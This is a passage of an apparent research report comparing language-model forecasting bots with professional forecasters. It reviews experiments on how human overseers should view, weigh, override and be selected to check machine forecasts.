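Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with language-model forecasters (bots) in a series now named FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the method for the Spring 2026 season. Ten professionals and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions on subjects such as politics, economics and technology. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' numbers. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts into one.

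The teams' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. At −20, the bots gave the actual outcome 57% when the professionals gave it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
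| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead of the bots by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The gap was smaller than in the spring, but the estimate was less precise. An approximate interval for the gap, calculated here from the p-value, is compatible with bots that typically gave an outcome anything from 66% to 74% where the professionals gave it 70%.

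Choosing the bots carefully made a large difference. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, so the near-tie does not apply to every language model with a search tool. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Wilson's spring analysis compares results by question type. The bots were behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and the 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.0) and ahead on the 27 numerical ones (+3.5). With so few questions, these differences are as fragile as those in the first HFC trial, and Wilson advises against giving them much weight.

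A single question can also move these averages. Metaculus gives the example of whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals gave it 78%, relying on his attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump. The bots gave it 20%, partly because they found no report that he planned to go. He did not attend. The head-to-head score for those two forecasts is +129. Over 99 questions, that would move the average by 1.3 points, slightly more than the professionals' lead in Spring 2026. That season, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but finished almost level, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. An overseer who is right more often than the machine may therefore be no more accurate on average.

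### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cups

ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that median. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

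The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from time series such as share prices and conflict counts, so they resemble the HFC questions that had model forecasts. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May 2026. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about a one-off event. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

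FutureEval's two teams answer the same questions, but ForecastBench's superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would compare with machines on later questions, and it warns that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the result, makes two further objections in *Not So Fast*. The first is that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. The second is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying would matter for oversight because a system that repeats a market price gets its accuracy largely from the people who traded in that market, and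 it would have no price to copy on a question that only one organisation asks.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete individually. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in Spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, by 20 August. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

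A Cup win shows that a bot can beat a strong human field, but it is weak evidence of how accurate bots are in general, because the winner is the best of many entrants on a short list of questions. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten midway through the summer, and another of the spring's leading bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches.

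### What statistical parity does and does not show

Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. The professionals could still be more accurate, since the intervals for both 2026 seasons of FutureEval include a true professional lead of more than three points.

Bots and professionals can be equally accurate on average even if bots are better on some questions and professionals are better on others. Human forecasts can also remain useful when bots match them on average, since in some tests combined human and language-model forecasts have been more accurate than either alone.

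The results don't apply directly to an ordinary office, because both the people and the AI systems in these comparisons are exceptional. An AI system that equals these forecasters is probably more accurate than a typical analyst on public questions. But an organisation that uses a plain chatbot should test that chatbot, because the systems compared here do more. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The organisation's analysts may also have information that no outside system can find, such as unpublished sales figures.

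The HFC's list of topics on which machines do well should not be applied to language models, because the reasons behind it have changed. In 2018, the software could not handle OPEC's PDF reports. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. Machines still have trouble accessing some sources, but different ones, such as web pages that depend on JavaScript. In the first trial, the machine was much worse than the volunteers on financial series. Astral Codex Ten's tentative judgment is that bots are now very slightly better than people in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere.

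### When the overseer is no longer the better forecaster

When an overseer who is more accurate than the machine disagrees with it, the machine is probably wrong. Suppose the overseer is right on 80% of yes-or-no calls, the machine is right on 65%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the overseer is right 68% of the time. That figure falls to 50% if they are equally accurate and to 32% if their accuracies are reversed. In the reversed case, an overseer who overrides the machine whenever they disagree will introduce more errors than they fix.

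Such an overseer needs a better reason to intervene than a different opinion, for example information that the machine lacked or evidence that it used an old figure or misread the question. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, put too much weight on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make. A reviewer can look for these faults without producing a better forecast. Checking for faults is a narrower task than forecasting, and someone who is good at one may not be good at the other.

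Managers also can no longer test the machine's accuracy by asking an experienced analyst whether its forecasts look sensible. They have to compare forecasts with outcomes, so people should keep forecasting a random sample of questions without seeing the machine's answers. FutureEval's bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to about one point behind in roughly a year, so managers who rely on a year-old comparison could easily assign questions to the wrong forecaster.

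## Choosing what overseers see before they judge

An overseer can judge a question from its text alone, or with a chart of past data, a chart and a machine forecast, or a model whose settings they can change. The HFC tried all four. Its results do not support a simple rule such as showing people as much as possible, and some differences between groups had little to do with what people saw. Later experiments with language models provide more evidence on how an assistant should present its reasoning and whether people should make their own forecast before seeing the machine's.

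In *SAGE*, Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) describe the display with a question about Japan's Nikkei 225 share index. Forecasters estimated how likely the index was to close below 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, or above 21,750 on a certain day. A chart of past prices let them see how often the index had been in each range, and a model could extend the line into the future. For questions without a series of numbers, such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer a military attack, SAGE could show a grid of how often similar events had happened before. In the second trial, the chart and any machine forecast appeared above the sliders for entering probabilities, so forecasters with access to a model saw its forecast before they gave their own.

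### The first trial's three groups

In the first trial, one group saw only the question, another also saw charts, and the last saw charts and machine forecasts. Beger and Ward report these average Brier scores (lower is better):

| | Question only | Chart | Chart and machine forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Paid workers | 0.44 | no participants | 0.43 |

Taken at face value, charts improved the volunteers' scores by 0.05, and adding the machine's forecast then worsened them by 0.12. Beger and Ward also ran two regressions on almost 47,000 human forecasts, one of which adjusted for the difficulty of each question. In both, seeing a chart helped and seeing a machine forecast hurt, but the effects were tiny. The display, the type of question and the type of forecaster together explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

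Even these small effects are doubtful, because the groups differed in other ways. Paid workers made 80% of the forecasts, but the organisers put them only in the question-only and machine-forecast groups. Pooling everyone would give the three groups averages of about 0.43, 0.25 and 0.42. Charts would then look very helpful, mainly because the chart group, which averaged 0.25, had no paid workers.

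Comparing only the volunteers avoids that problem, but another remains. Of the 156 questions, 101 had no data to plot, six had a chart but no machine forecast, and 49 had both. On the 101 questions without data, all three groups saw the same thing, so their scores should have been about equal. They were not:

| Volunteers' average score | Question only | Chart | Chart and machine forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
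| Questions without data | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Questions with a chart and a machine forecast | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The chart group scored better than the question-only group by 0.05 whether or not a question came with a chart, so the charts themselves explain none of its lead. The group with machine forecasts was behind the question-only group by 0.07 on questions where it saw no forecast, and by only 0.04 where it did. By that comparison, the chart and forecast together improved scores by 0.03, the opposite of the headline result. The 0.03 is unreliable because the question-only volunteers made just 274 forecasts on the questions with data, but it still makes the 0.37 poor evidence against showing people a machine forecast. The regressions have the same weakness because they include no term for each person's group.

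Beger and Ward considered whether seeing charts also helped people on questions that had none, perhaps by reminding them to think about past frequencies. Two results count against this. The group with machine forecasts saw the same charts but did worse than the question-only group on questions without data, so the machine forecasts would have to have done more harm than the charts did good. Within the chart group, people who forecast often were also no better on questions without charts than people who had made only a few forecasts.

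Beger and Ward do not explain the chart group's advantage. Few volunteers took part, so the group may have had better forecasters by chance. On ten questions they examined more closely, the question-only group had eight volunteers, the chart group had 20 and the group with machine forecasts had 40. The comparison is also uncertain because software faults showed some forecasters wrong data, and the team could not reconstruct exactly who saw what. The chart for the question about Iraqi oil was also wrong, because it used the inaccurate substitute source mentioned earlier.

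In the larger comparison, among paid workers, the display made almost no difference. On questions with a machine forecast, they averaged 0.39 without any aid and 0.38 with the chart and forecast. On questions without data, both groups averaged 0.45. The paid workers had little to gain by copying the machine, which also averaged 0.39, and the volunteers would have done worse by copying it. The first trial is therefore not a good reason for an organisation to hide its AI's forecast if the AI is more accurate than its reviewers.

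Showing people a good forecast may do little to improve their own. Beger and Ward examined the ten questions on which the machine beat every human group. Its scores on these questions were 55% better than the average across groups. Yet volunteers who could see its forecasts scored 24% worse than that average, and paid workers who could see them did no better than those who could not.

A different design avoids most of the first trial's problems. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups in chat rooms forecast 34 baseball games, with AI agents in some of the rooms. The researchers switched the agents to the other rooms after every question and reshuffled the people between sets of questions. Everyone forecast both with and without the agents, so a few talented people could not make one condition look better. An organisation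 can do the same by randomly choosing the display for each reviewer and question. This also requires fewer reviewers than using separate groups.

### The second trial's displays

The second trial had no mixture of volunteers and paid workers. The USC team randomly assigned its forecasters to three groups. One group of 190 saw charts and news articles, 158 people also saw the forecast of a standard time-series model, and 199 could adjust the model. Charts, like model forecasts, were available for fewer than half of the questions. The human-only control, on its separate site, had neither. Benjamin and colleagues give these standardised Brier scores (below 0 is better than average):

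| Display | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
| Charts and model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

The control had a better median than any SAGE group, so the typical participant did no better with the aids. The two sites differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the aids did harm. Within SAGE, where random assignment makes the groups comparable, both groups that could see model forecasts had slightly better medians than the group with charts alone.

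The model forecasts look most useful at the 25th percentile, the score that the best quarter of results reached or beat. That score was −0.537 with model forecasts and −0.486 in the control. The gap was wider on questions with charts, where the scores were −0.618 and −0.545. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones.

The same numbers could also arise if the model made people more confident. Confident forecasts score better when they are right and worse when they are wrong, so the best scores would improve, the worst would get worse, and the average might hardly change. The group with model forecasts did have the widest spread of scores. The standard deviations suggest that the table reports scores on individual questions, because they would probably be well below 1 if Benjamin and colleagues had first averaged each person's results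 over dozens of questions. If the scores are for individual questions, the best quarter came from many different people on questions where they did well, and is weak evidence of who was skilled.

A researcher could test the two explanations with the public data by identifying skilled forecasters from their results in the first half of the season, then comparing the displays on the same people's forecasts in the second half. An organisation that starts showing its reviewers a machine forecast should check their worst misses as well as their average score, because a display that increases confidence can make both the best and the worst forecasts more extreme.

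### Letting people adjust the model

SAGE's adjustable model was meant to reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Benjamin and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

SAGE offered several ways to do so. One menu changed the model, for example from a standard time-series method to a random walk, which treats the latest value as the best guess for the future. Another changed the period of past data used to fit the model. Forecasters could also enter their own mean and variance for the quantity, and the system converted these into probabilities. If the system used a normal curve, a mean of 21,000 and a standard deviation of 500 on the Nikkei question would give about 18% to the lowest range, 75% to the middle and 7% to the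 highest.

Forecasters rarely used any of these options. The group that had them had the best mean score of the three SAGE groups, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, where it could adjust a time-series model, so its lead must have come from the other questions. In the first trial, too, a group appeared to benefit from a feature on questions that lacked it.

The second trial therefore provides little evidence about whether control over a model reduces algorithm aversion, because few people used that control. It measured the effect of offering the options, which was not clearly positive. SAGE mainly paid its forecasters a fixed weekly amount, so they had little reason to spend time comparing statistical models, and many may not have known how to choose a variance. More people might have used a simpler control, such as a single slider that moves the machine's forecast up or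 down.

Using models more would not necessarily improve forecasts. A forecaster who tries four models and keeps the one closest to their own view is submitting their own opinion, even though it looks like a model forecast. Language models make this easy, because a reviewer can rephrase the question or object to the answer until the number changes. An organisation that lets people adjust its AI should save the forecast produced before anyone intervened, and score it as well as the adjusted one.

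### Experiments with language-model assistants

With a chat assistant, unlike with SAGE's charts, people can ask for an explanation, a criticism of their own reasoning, or a number. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) gave 991 online participants six questions with numerical answers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Each participant had one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers told one of these to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). The third was an older, weaker model that they told not to give forecasts.

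The team measured each person's error in units that made the questions comparable:

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error, without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

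The better-instructed assistant reduced average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is odd because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For the Mediterranean crossings, it overestimated the true number by 471%, compared with 20% for the other assistant.

Much of the puzzle is explained by one question, which asked about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Some participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price. The true figure was far higher than most of their guesses, and the biased assistant happened to push people upwards. Without that question, the superforecaster instructions reduced the error by 41% and the biased instructions by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made this second comparison after seeing the data, so it needs replicating.

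The last column matters to an organisation that combines several reviewers' forecasts. Individuals with the biased assistant had smaller errors than those with the weak model, but the error of their median forecast was nearly twice that of the weak-model group. The biased assistant may have prevented wild guesses but pushed everyone in the same direction, so their remaining errors no longer cancelled out. Five reviewers who consult the same AI provide less independent information than five who do not, even if each becomes more accurate.

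Every group in the experiment had an assistant, so Schoenegger and colleagues could not show that having one is better than having none. They also did not test whether people with the assistant beat the assistant alone. Ming's pilot, described earlier, made both comparisons and found that access to a model helped people a little on average, but they still did much worse than the models alone.

The people behind that average used the assistant in very different ways. On the HFC's scale, where lower is better, the 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answer averaged 0.208, compared with 0.294 for people who had no model. Nine others used the model to check a guess they had already made. They averaged 0.634, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.85, and these people chose their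 own way of working, so the method may not have caused the poor scores. Still, many organisations that ask a person to consult an AI expect them to use it this way, and they should check that it works.

Ming also tried an assistant that withheld its answers and asked questions instead. Among its 30 users, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those who had an ordinary assistant. But the people who would otherwise have copied an answer averaged 0.298, no better than people without a model. Users also rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding answers may encourage some people to think harder, but it removes the benefit for those who would have done best to accept them.

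Overseers could also be shown the number with arguments for and against it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people gave odds on questions with two possible answers, before and after seeing a language model's guess. Some also read arguments that the model had written for each answer. In an exploratory analysis, these people were more accurate than the others when the model's guess was wrong. Those who did not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. There was no evidence that participants overall beat the model.

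Explaining only the AI's own answer may be less useful. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that they were no more accurate when they saw an AI's diagnoses with explanations than when they saw the diagnoses alone. For a forecasting system, it would be reasonable to test a display that gives the probability, the strongest case on each side and the evidence behind it.

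An overseer who can't see the evidence behind an AI's forecast may mistake repetition for confirmation. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release on WebWire from November 2026, describes research that found AI assistance can reduce accuracy when people don't realise that the AI is telling them something they already know. Suppose a reviewer reads a news report and gives an event a 70% chance, and an AI that has read the same report also says 70%. If the reviewer treats these as two independent pieces of evidence and multiplies the odds, starting from an even chance, they will go up to 84%, even though the AI's forecast added no new evidence. A list of the AI's sources, with the date of each, would let the reviewer see the overlap.

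### Whether the person or the machine should go first

SAGE showed people the machine's forecast before they made their own. Many later experiments reverse this order, using a judge–advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, people make a prediction, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer.

People who see the machine's answer first may accept it without enough checking (automation bias). They may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports one experiment with more than 800 people in which access to AI advice reduced "don't know" answers by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 17. When accuracy had consequences for the participants, correct answers still fell by about 11 points. The advice must often have been wrong for accuracy to fall, so these figures do not apply to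 a reliable AI. But overseers of any system need to be able to say that they have no good reason to confirm or change a forecast.

A machine's forecast can still influence people who have already made their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in pathology images with and without an AI's estimate. In their final answers, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own independent estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, and they moved towards the AI whether or not this made them more accurate. Time pressure appeared to increase the AI's influence.

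This pull matters if a formula later combines the reviewer's forecast with the machine's. Suppose the reviewer's first forecast is 20%, the machine's is 60%, and the reviewer gives the machine's forecast a weight of 0.44 when revising. The revised forecast is about 38%. If the organisation then averages this equally with the machine's forecast, the result is about 49%, and the machine's forecast has received 72% of the weight instead of the intended half. Using the reviewer's first forecast in the formula would avoid this and give 40%.

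Experienced forecasters may be less susceptible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that the typical errors of language models had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, and found none. But the study had no data on which forecasters had used a language model. Its subjects were also practised forecasters who cared about calibration, and a reviewer with a queue of forecasts to approve is under different pressures.

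The main argument against asking people for their own answer first is that they tend to stick to it even when the machine is right. Berger and colleagues measured this across ten datasets covering subjects such as medical images, online reviews and deepfakes, but not world events. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgment only 34% of the time, and they kept a correct judgment 80% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. With an accurate machine, rejecting correct advice causes more errors than rejecting wrong advice prevents.

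When a person answers first and disagrees with the AI, a second person can settle the disagreement. Berger and colleagues compared this approach, their hybrid rule described earlier, with ordinary AI advice. The hybrid rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI was correct, the second person, who had not seen its answer, agreed with it 71% of the time.

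Some of that advantage comes from extra work, because the rule needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the rule was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the advice. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the rule did about 10 points better. An organisation that employs overseers mainly to catch rare but serious errors might reasonably show them the advice and accept lower average accuracy.

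People can also improve numerical forecasts by revising their first attempt after seeing advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice from an AI or a human expert, and revised it. They gave the AI's advice slightly more than half the weight, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average in every part of the experiment. This supports letting people see advice at some point, but comparing forecasts before and after advice cannot show whether people would have done better by seeing it first.

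This evidence doesn't settle whether people reviewing forecasts of world events should see the machine's forecast before making their own. But independent forecasts also have a practical advantage, because they provide the people-only score, which can't be measured if reviewers always see the machine's forecast first.

The best order therefore depends on the overseer's role. Someone whose forecast goes into a formula should submit it before seeing the machine's, and the formula should use that version. Someone with the power to override the machine could also forecast first on important questions and a random sample of the rest, then see the machine's forecast and decide whether to override it. The organisation should store the person's first forecast, the machine's forecast and the final one. Someone who only checks whether the machine used the right data needs to see its forecast and sources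 from the start, and gains little from forecasting first.

The machine's forecast has to be independent too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a language model can find human forecasts in its training data or search results and copy them. Within an organisation, an AI that can search internal documents might find a reviewer's memo and repeat the reviewer's estimate, which would then look like confirmation. The AI should therefore make its first forecast without access to documents that contain human forecasts. It can see the human forecasts afterwards, which may improve its accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models became 17 to 28% more accurate after researchers gave them the median human forecast.

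## Choosing and training the people who may override the machine

People who can override a machine's forecasts must decide how much of each one to keep, because accepting them all adds nothing and replacing them all with their own opinions wastes an accurate machine. Researchers used the HFC to estimate how closely forecasters followed a model whose forecasts they could see, find out who forecasts well, and test whether a short course makes people more accurate.

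### How far forecasters followed the machine

Abeliuk and colleagues treated each submitted forecast as a mixture of two numbers:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

Here x is the person's prior belief (the probability they would have given without the machine), m is the machine forecast, and y is the forecast they submitted. The person puts weight α on their own view and 1 − α on the machine forecast, so α is 1 for someone who ignores the machine and 0 for someone who copies it.

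The average α, the weight a person gave to their own prior, was 0.86. At that weight, a person with a prior of 40% who saw a machine forecast of 80% would submit 0.86 × 40% + 0.14 × 80%, or about 46%.

SAGE showed people the machine's forecast before they gave their own, so there was no record of what they would have forecast without it. The researchers inferred this from a group that saw the same charts without a machine forecast. Suppose that group averages 40% on a question, the machine forecast is 80%, and the people who see it average 46%. Their average is 6 points higher, out of a gap of 40, so they gave the machine forecast a weight of 15%. The method is much less precise when the gap is small. If the machine forecast were 45%, an error of one point in the average of the people who saw it would change the estimated weight by 20 percentage points.

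The spread of the forecasts is a limited check on α, because the statistical fit used both the spread and the average of the forecasts to estimate it. If everyone moves the same share of the way towards one number, the standard deviation of their forecasts shrinks by the factor α. The variance was 0.073 without the machine forecast and 0.052 with it. (The paper's text appears to swap the labels of the two groups.) The square root of 0.052/0.073 is about 0.84, close to the estimated 0.86.

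The estimate also describes groups, not individuals. If 14 people in 100 copied the machine and the other 86 ignored it, the average forecast would move as far as if all 100 gave the machine a weight of 14%. An organisation that stores each reviewer's first and final forecasts can calculate α for each person and tell these patterns apart.

Abeliuk and colleagues do not say which trial their data come from, but it must be the first. Their example question was about the South Korean won's exchange rate on 29 June 2018, and their forecasters were unpaid volunteers, whereas the second trial paid everyone. The paid workers who distort other comparisons from the first trial therefore do not affect this one.

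The two groups of volunteers may also have differed in skill from the start, which would make one an imperfect guide to what the other would have thought. In Beger and Ward's figures, the machine-forecast group did worse than the chart group even on questions where both saw the same thing. Abeliuk and colleagues partly corrected for this by splitting the forecasters into a more and a less accurate half, using 126 questions that had neither charts nor machine forecasts, and estimating a separate prior for each half. This adjustment is coarse, so the exact figure of 0.86 is uncertain, but it is still good evidence that most volunteers gave the machine little weight.

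### Who relied on the machine, and when

The more accurate half relied on the machine about twice as much as the other half. These weights come from the paper's regression coefficients:

| Weight on the machine | More accurate half | Less accurate half |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15% | 7% |
| Machine more helpful than usual, by one standard deviation | 20% | 9% |
| Machine supported the group's existing view | 20% | 15% |

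A model was more "helpful" on a question if it beat a larger share of the people who had no machine forecast. Nobody could know this at the time, so forecasters who relied more on helpful models must have noticed something about them. The machine "supported" a group's view if its forecast was at least as far in the direction the group already leaned. For a group at 60%, a machine forecast of 80% would count as support and one of 45% would not.

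Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that only the best forecasters relied on the model when they could expect it to do well. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because although the effect of helpfulness was too small to distinguish from zero among the less accurate half, the difference between the two halves was only about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance. The regression also explained only about 17% of the variation in α. The researchers could not tell whether recognising a good model makes people accurate or whether engaged forecasters are better at both.

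The less accurate half of forecasters doubled the weight they gave the machine's prediction when it supported their view. In the researchers' simulations, this habit was most harmful when the model was poor. When a good model agrees with a forecaster, both are probably right, but agreement from a poor model can make a mistaken forecaster more confident.

The low average weight was probably sensible in 2018. On the 49 questions with machine forecasts, volunteers who could not see them were clearly more accurate than the machine. In the simulations, more trust in the model improved forecasts where it beat most people and worsened them elsewhere, and the losses were somewhat larger than the gains. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest telling forecasters how well the model is likely to do on each question, based on its data source and format.

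When the machine is very accurate, the same habit gives up much of the possible gain in accuracy. Suppose the machine's 80% is the true chance, and the overseer's 40% reflects no information that the machine lacked. Moving to 46% removes only 26% of the overseer's avoidable squared error (1 − 0.86²), whereas using the machine's forecast unchanged would remove all of it.

A high α does not prove algorithm aversion, because people also discount advice from other people. Abeliuk and colleagues could not separate confidence in one's own view from distrust of the machine. Detecting aversion requires giving people the same advice labelled once as human and once as machine. The paper cites an earlier experiment that did this and found that people moved less towards advice when they thought it came from a statistical method. SAGE's forecasters gave less weight to models with a worse record, but that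 may be ordinary caution. It would be aversion only if they gave more weight to a human adviser with the same record.

Automation bias is the opposite fault, and an acceptance rate cannot reveal either one. Suppose three reviewers each disagree with the machine on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the machine is right on 70 of them:

| Reviewer | Correct machine answers accepted | Wrong machine answers accepted | Final answers correct |
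|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70 at random | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 |
| Accepts 70 selectively | 63 of 70 | 7 of 30 | 86 |
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |

The first two reviewers accept equally often, but the first would do better by never intervening. A manager therefore has to count the two kinds of acceptance separately to tell whether a reviewer trusts the machine too much or too little.

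### Finding skilled overseers

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 measures of forecasting skill and compared many of them using data from 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and, for measures based on forecasts, tested how well results on one half predicted accuracy on the other.

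| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two people | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 77% | After questions resolve |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.52 | 67% | Once others have forecast |
| Small updates | 0.45 | 65% | Once people revise forecasts |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 60% | Once people revise forecasts |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 59% | Before forecasting starts |
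| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 53% | Before forecasting starts |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 50% | Before forecasting starts |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% | Before forecasting starts |

Assuming normal distributions, the third column converts each correlation into the chance that, in a random pair of people, the one who does better on that measure is also the more accurate forecaster. The conversion is consistent with a separate result that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe. In about 65% of pairs, the person whose forecasts on 30 questions were closer to the crowd's was the more accurate one.

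A track record is the best guide, but it takes time to build. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions. Fewer questions can be enough. An earlier analysis of similar data split the questions into two halves, with about 21 per person in each, and found a correlation of 0.75 between people's scores in the two halves. In the HFC's second trial, each half had about 27 questions per person, but the correlation was only 0.54, partly because one half came later in the season and people's relative skill may have changed.

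A standard formula for test reliability, applied to these results, implies that each person would need about 30 resolved questions per set at the first rate, and about 90 at the second, to reach a correlation of 0.8 between two equally long sets. The ranking would still need regular updating, because forecasters' leaderboard ranks had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between consecutive seasons of the Good Judgment Project.

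Scores have to account for when each candidate answered, as well as how hard the questions were. Forecasting usually gets easier as the closing date approaches, so someone who always answers in the last week can look more skilled than someone who answers in the first.

Tests are most useful before there are outcomes to judge people by. The most predictive ones measure reasoning with numbers, for example through number series or word problems whose obvious answer is wrong. HFC forecasters took 106 test items in the first trial and 36 in the second, and the shorter set predicted accuracy almost as well. In both trials, past performance became a better predictor than the tests once 20 questions had resolved. Among the first trial's volunteers, however, the number of forecasts a person had made was more informative than their accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved. The second trial's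 paid workers had to forecast every week, so activity distinguished them less.

How forecasters update their predictions also gives early evidence of their accuracy. A forecaster who moves from 40% to 45% and then to 52% as news arrives is usually more accurate than one who jumps from 40% to 80% and back to 30%. An employer might prefer this measure to an intelligence test because, as Atanasov and Himmelstein note, personnel rules may restrict intelligence testing at work. But the employer should probably not reward frequent updates, since anyone can make small, meaningless changes.

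Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that measuring forecasters by their closeness to the crowd may miss accurate people with unusual views. That is a more serious drawback for choosing overseers, because an overseer is useful when they disagree with the machine and are right. If the crowd consists of colleagues who have already seen the machine's forecast, the measure will favour people who copy that forecast.

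A contribution score avoids this problem by comparing the accuracy of a group's combined forecast with and without a given person. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make the same forecast while one makes a very different one. The 19 may all be repeating the same information, and the other may know something useful that an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal. To choose overseers, an organisation could include the machine in the group and measure how much each candidate improves the combined forecast. It would need many resolved questions, because one person's contribution is usually small.

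Seniority and confidence are poor substitutes for these measures. Forecasters' education was weakly correlated with their accuracy in the HFC's first trial (0.13) and hardly at all in the second (0.03). In a study of clinical trials, doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly worse than outside observers at predicting its result, though the difference was not statistically significant. Subject knowledge may still matter for other parts of the job. For example, someone who knows how a ministry compiles its oil figures is more likely to notice that the machine has used the wrong series.

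### What half an hour of training achieved

The SAGE team also tested whether training improves the forecasters an organisation already has. Benjamin and colleagues report that, in the second trial, the team randomly assigned people either to take a course of about 30 minutes or to read popular forecasting articles without practical tips. Those assigned to the course took it once, in their second active week, and could return to it later. The course used cartoon characters to teach probability, explain how each of SAGE's models worked, and show how to avoid trusting a model too much or too little.

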